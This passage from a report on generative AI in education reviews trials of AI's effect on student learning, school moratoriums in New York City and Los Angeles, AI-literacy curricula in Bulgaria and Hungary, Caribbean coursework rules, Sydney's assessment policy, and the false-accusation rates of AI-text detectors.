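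Other researchers would have to examine the raw data to settle these doubts. The direction of the effect is credible, because it matches the Turkish trial and the records of the American mathematics platform ALEKS. Rismanchian and colleagues found that on supervised ALEKS questions, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 25% for problems that students can easily paste into a chatbot, relative to problems that they can't. A student who used to get 80% right would now get 75%. This loss is much smaller than the Chinese estimate, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the ALEKS average includes students who never used AI.

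### Better tutoring or less effort

Supporters of AI tutoring argue that it gives many students a tutor they could never afford, one that answers at any hour and adapts to what they know. In a five-month Python course for 770 Taiwanese high school students, everyone had the same AI tutor, but some received practice problems chosen to fit how they were learning, while the others worked through a fixed sequence. The students with chosen problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam without AI. In a separate trial, Kestin and colleagues found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time with a specially designed AI tutor than in an interactive class.

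Even a general chatbot can help students learn. In the Middlebury College experiment, Contractor and Reyes found that undergraduates with access to AI learned more about an unfamiliar topic than those without it, and still knew more a week later. The students with AI spent less time drafting text and more time reading and searching for information, and they enjoyed the work more.

The opposing argument is that students learn by doing the work that AI takes over. Recalling a fact or struggling with a problem strengthens memory more than reading a finished solution does. Barcaui's experiment with 85 Brazilian business students fits this view. Students with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours preparing a presentation, while those without AI spent 5.8 hours, but the ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. They may have learned less because they spent less time on the topic, as the argument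 would lead us to expect, but the experiment can't show how they would have done with equal time.

The effort argument explains why practice marks rose and exam marks fell in Turkey, and why Chinese pupils who still spent a long time on homework lost little. It explains the Middlebury result less easily, because those students did less of the drafting and learned more. The argument works there only if drafting taught them less about the topic than the reading that replaced it. The tutoring argument explains the gains at Middlebury and in Sierra Leone, but not the lower grades at the American university or the GPT Tutor group's lack of any gain in the exam.

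The two arguments are compatible if the effect depends on which work AI replaces. Students lose little by having a chatbot format their references, but if it solves the equations for them, they miss the practice the homework was meant to provide. At Middlebury, students who used AI mainly for explanations wrote better unaided essays a week later, while those who had it generate text lost the improvement they had shown with AI. The students chose how to use AI, however, so the difference may reflect who they were rather than how they used it.

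The evidence that students learn more if they have to try a task before consulting AI is weak. Singh and colleagues tested this requirement with 97 graduate students in three groups and found no significant difference in later test scores. With about 32 students per group, the trial had about a one-in-two chance of missing an effect of half a standard deviation, so the result doesn't rule out a useful benefit. A more decisive trial would randomly assign students to use the same chatbot only for explanations, only for finished answers, or not at all, and test them months later.

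AI may also be unable to replace much of what makes human tutoring work. The researcher Matthew Kraft told Education Week (2026) that AI can't ensure high attendance, sustained tutoring or strong relationships.

### What students' impressions can add

Students are poor judges of how much they have learned with AI. In the Turkish trial, students who copied from GPT Base didn't think they had learned less. In an experiment in England with 344 pupils aged 14 and 15, those who took notes understood and remembered a text better than those who only used a chatbot. Yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

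One reason is that students who struggle with a problem often take the struggle as a sign that they aren't learning, while a clear answer from AI makes the material seem easy. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the researchers behind the Chinese study called this apparent ease a deceptive sense of fluency.

Students' favourable impressions of AI are sometimes right. In a trial with 58 American high school students, those who used an interactive AI textbook liked it better than an ordinary digital one and also scored higher several days later. But students in other trials liked AI just as much and learned no more, so we can't tell from students' enthusiasm whether a tool works.

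In the Digital Education Council's survey, 19% of AI users said they retained less. The true share could be higher, since the Turkish students who learned less didn't notice it, or lower, if some of the 19% were repeating a common worry.

Students can still report things an exam doesn't measure, such as whether they enjoy the work, find feedback clear or feel confident enough to continue. In a German trial, 391 pupils received feedback on their English essays from either a teacher or GPT-4. They found immediate AI feedback more useful and motivating, but their later writing was no better. Greater motivation could improve their writing if it led them to practise more over a school year, but a short trial would not detect this.

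## How schools and universities have responded

Schools and universities have responded to AI mainly by restricting it, teaching pupils about it, setting common rules for coursework, and changing how they assess students. There is very little evidence on whether any of these improves learning. Hungary's pilot of lessons about AI, for example, gathered opinions instead of test scores.

### Restriction: New York City and Los Angeles

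The two largest school districts in the United States restricted student use of generative AI in the first week of September 2026.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Announced by | The mayor and the schools chancellor, 2 September | District officials, 1 September |
| Pupils covered | Up to eighth grade (about age 14) | All pupils |
| Older pupils | Limited use, for topics such as AI literacy | Same restriction |
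| Period | The 2026–27 school year | The 2026–27 school year, while the district writes guidelines |

Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Chancellor Kamar Samuels called New York's measure a one-year moratorium. It affects about two thirds of pupils, nearly 600,000 according to News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026). Gould's *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (2026) details the rules, based on four people's descriptions of a presentation by city education officials. Pupils with disabilities and those learning English may still use assistive technology, and e-books, coding assignments and robotics are also exempt. Teachers may not use AI for grading.

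New York combined the moratorium with limits on screens. Most pupils up to second grade may not use individual devices in class, and older pupils have limits on laptop time through eighth grade. If results change this year, it will be hard to tell whether the AI moratorium or the screen limits caused the change.

Los Angeles enforces its restriction with software that blocks all generative AI tools on the laptops and tablets it gives to pupils. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reported that the decision surprised both the school board and parents. A district committee was just starting to reconsider how pupils and teachers should use AI. On the day officials announced the block, the local news site LAist published *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026), which told readers how they could help decide that question.

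Both districts had restricted AI before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks a month later. By May 2023 New York's chancellor at the time was ready to "embrace" it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Los Angeles launched its own AI platform, Ed, in March 2024, but it later failed, according to Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*.

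The best argument for restricting AI is that pupils learn by doing the work it would do for them. In the Turkish trial, students practised with an ordinary chatbot in supervised sessions at school and then did worse in the exam. Younger children may have more to lose, because they are still learning to write and calculate.

The main objection is that schools can block AI on their own networks and devices but not at home. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*, notes that pupils can still open ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude on their own phones. RAND's survey suggests that many American middle school pupils already use AI for homework without clear permission.

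Supporters can fairly reply that the restriction still protects class time, when a teacher is there to help pupils who get stuck. They can add that it protects younger children, who use AI less than teenagers and are less likely to have their own phone. But the large losses in the Chinese study were concentrated among pupils who rushed through their homework, and a block on school laptops does little to prevent that. It would help more if teachers also moved important written work into the classroom, as the English teacher in Kingston did.

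A restriction can also keep out tools that help. Pupils in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone gained from lessons with Gemini, and New York's moratorium covers both grades. But the American trial with nearly 7,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 found no overall benefit from an AI tutor, so pupils in these grades may lose little from a year without AI.

Neither moratorium has lasted long enough for anyone to evaluate its effect on a full year's results. New York could compare the change in its eighth graders' test scores with the change in similar districts that still allow AI. It would also need to ask pupils how much they use AI at home, because finding no difference could mean either that AI in class does not affect scores or that pupils used it after school instead.

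### Teaching about AI: Bulgaria

Bulgaria's education ministry wants AI and digital literacy in the curriculum from third to twelfth grade, roughly ages 9 to 18. It drafted amendments to a 2015 ordinance on general education, and the national ombudsman, Velislava Delcheva, supported them in spring 2026, according to BTA's *Ombudsman Backs Proposed Integration of AI in School Curricula*. The ministry has also drafted a framework that defines AI literacy in school education.

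An ordinance would go further than the ministry's existing advice. In May 2024 the ministry issued guidelines on AI in schools, but they are not binding and leave many decisions to head teachers, according to Better Internet for Kids, a European Commission platform. They suggest, for example, using AI to create lessons or to analyse grades and absences to identify pupils at risk of dropping out. If the curriculum changed, pupils' lessons about AI would depend less on whether their head teacher is interested in the subject.

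BNT reported that the changes could take effect as early as the next school year and that teachers would receive training. In September 2026 the minister, Georgi Valchev, promised that the ministry would soon propose ways for every teacher to bring AI into lessons without too much effort, according to Fakti.bg. Mediapool reported in *Нова платформа ще дава на учителите уроци за STEM и изкуствен интелект* (2026) that teachers gained free access in October to more than 100 lessons, projects and other resources on AI, science and technology. On 6 November, News.bg was still asking in a headline when AI would enter teaching, and its article said this needed balance and public agreement.

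The proposal covers both teaching pupils about AI, such as how to check its answers and recognise its biases, and using AI to teach other subjects. The teachers BNT interviewed talked mostly about the second. Petinka Karcheva, who teaches primary school, hoped AI would make worksheets for pupils working at different speeds, for example when some fourth graders struggle with division.

The argument for teaching about AI is that nearly all the pupils in the Bulgarian survey already use it, but only 6.5% learned to do so mainly at school. Other governments also accept this argument. On 18 June 2026, the European Commission and the OECD presented an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools, with classroom examples (European Commission, *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*).

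The main objection is that schools aren't ready to teach it. Delcheva supports the change, but she warned that it could widen the gaps between schools and between regions, and that teachers would need good training. She also pointed out that schools have no clear way to assess the new skills. Fewer than half of the teachers in the Bulgarian survey said they show pupils how to check AI content critically, so many teachers would have to start teaching this.

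The reply is that pupils won't wait for their teachers to be ready. Many have already learned to use AI from friends, TikTok or YouTube, and a short lesson from a cautious teacher is probably better than that. Training and ready-made lessons can also help weaker schools catch up. Delcheva recommended that the ministry consider a list of certified, safe AI tools, which would save each school from vetting them alone.

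It is less clear that lessons about AI change what pupils do. A pupil who can explain why chatbots invent facts may still have one write an essay. The OECD found no average link between such lessons and PISA science scores after adjusting for background, but a science test is a poor measure of whether pupils have become better at judging AI.

Hungary tested AI lessons before introducing them widely. In the pilot, nearly 1,700 students at 60 vocational institutions took ten hours of lessons, according to Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training. Many students already knew the basics and were most interested in practical uses. Students and teachers asked for more time and more practical tasks, so the organisers extended the course to 12 hours. In the second semester of 2025/26, it became a separate course for ninth graders at all Hungarian vocational schools.

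The pilot helped improve the course, but interest in the lessons does not show that pupils learned from them. Bulgaria could test the new lessons better by introducing them a year early in a random half of its schools. Researchers could then give pupils in both halves AI-written texts containing deliberate errors and compare how many errors each group finds. They could also check whether the lessons made pupils less likely to let AI do their homework.

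### Common rules for coursework: the Caribbean

The Caribbean Examinations Council (CXC) sets secondary school exams for Jamaica and other countries and territories in the region. In many subjects, part of the grade has come from school-based assessments, projects that pupils complete during the course and their teachers mark. Pupils do much of this work at home, where they can use AI unseen.

The council's governors approved a policy framework on 6 December 2024, which CXC published as the *Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2025). It is for secondary schools, although the council considers the general principles suitable for primary schools too. The council can enforce its own exam regulations, but education ministries decide what happens in ordinary lessons, so much of the framework is recommendations to them.

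Few ministries had rules of their own at the time. In November 2024 the council asked 16 of them how far they had got:

| Stage of AI policy | Ministries |
|---|---|
| Finished | 0 |
| Developing one | 4 |
| Planning to include AI in another policy | 1 (Jamaica) |
| Not started | 11 |

The framework accepts that students will use AI for assignments. It requires graded work to be original and properly cited, but does not apply this rule to work done only to prepare for exams. A student could therefore use ChatGPT to generate practice questions but could not submit a ChatGPT essay as coursework.

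The council also wants teachers to assess how pupils reached a result as well as the result. It recommends case studies, presentations, portfolios and tasks in which pupils justify their decisions. It says teachers should moderate pupils' performance and people should verify any AI output that affects a grade. The council promises to monitor how schools apply the principles, but the framework gives no dates for this.

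The council cited its own use of AI in the document. The references include a prompt to Microsoft Copilot asking for a public policy on AI in Caribbean schools, and another to Meta AI about academic integrity. This follows the framework's rule on citation, though the prompts don't show how much of the text came from the chatbots.

Common rules matter because pupils across the region compete for places and jobs with the same qualification. If one school lets pupils use AI to draft a project and another forbids it, the same grade no longer represents the same work. The main objection is that a rule on originality is hard to enforce when nobody sees the pupil working. The framework's solution is to look at how the work was done, but AI can also write a convincing account of that. Pupils will find it much harder to pass off AI's work as their own if they have to explain the project face to face.

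The Jamaica Gleaner reported in 2026 that the council was scrapping its traditional school-based assessments because of AI. That suggests the council no longer trusted the safeguards to protect this kind of coursework, less than two years after approving them. Removing the coursework means pupils can't get unseen help with it, but they may lose a reason to carry out a long project, which a timed exam can't easily replace.

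### Supervised and open assessment: the University of Sydney

Universities also have to deal with students using AI for essays and take-home assignments. In November 2024, the University of Sydney announced a policy that divides assessments into two kinds, and it began introducing the policy in 2025. *Secure* assessments, which include exams and oral tests, are supervised in person, and students may use AI in them only if their teachers allow it. In *open* assessments, which include essays and projects done at home, students may use AI if they acknowledge it, and teachers can't forbid it.

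The university reasons that it can enforce a ban only where students are supervised. If it banned AI at home, students who ignored the ban would gain an advantage over honest students who obeyed it. Supervision seems to make a difference, judging by response times on the ALEKS placement test.

Critics of supervised assessment object that it is expensive and tests a narrower range of skills. For example, giving 300 students a 15-minute oral exam each takes 75 hours of an examiner's time, not counting marking or a second examiner. Written exams are cheaper, but they reward fast writing and can't test whether a student can work on a research question for two months.

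The reply is that a university can hold secure, supervised assessments at a few points in the degree, enough to confirm that students have learned what they need, and leave the rest open. This lets it keep long projects and limit the cost. It also gives students a reason to learn from open assignments, because they will need the knowledge later without AI.

That incentive works only if students know when they are falling behind. In the Turkish trial, students who copied from the chatbot learned less without noticing. A student who relies on AI for every open essay could likewise fall behind and not find out until the final exam. Short supervised tests early in the course would reveal the problem while there was still time to change. The ALEKS results support using supervision to measure what students can do alone, but they don't show that students learn more under Sydney's system.

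### Can software detect AI text?

Universities would have less need to change their assessments if software could reliably detect AI-written essays. The best detectors have improved greatly. In a 2025 working paper, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested several on human and AI texts. The best commercial detector, Pangram, made almost no errors on medium-length and long texts, while an open-source detector wrongly flagged many human texts as AI-written.

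Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations, because most essays may be honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays contain forbidden AI text, and a detector finds 90 of them. The share of accusations that are wrong then depends on how often it flags an honest essay:

| Honest essays wrongly flagged | Number of the 900 | Share of all accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 or 5 | 5% |
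| 1% | 9 | 9% |
| 5% | 45 | 33% |

If only 20 of about 1,000 essays contained AI text, and a detector caught 18 of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about ten accusations would be false, more than a third of the total. False accusations therefore make up a larger share of the total when cheating is rare.

Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. Australia's public broadcaster later reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, and had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation. Some of those dismissals may reflect a lack of proof rather than the student's innocence. Students who wrote their essays on their own, however, have no easy way to show it unless they kept their drafts.

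A detector also can't show whether a student broke a rule. At Sydney, students may use AI text in an open assignment if they acknowledge it. A student who had AI plan the whole argument but wrote every sentence alone might pass any detector, although about half of the American faculty in the AAC&U and Elon survey would call following such an outline cheating.
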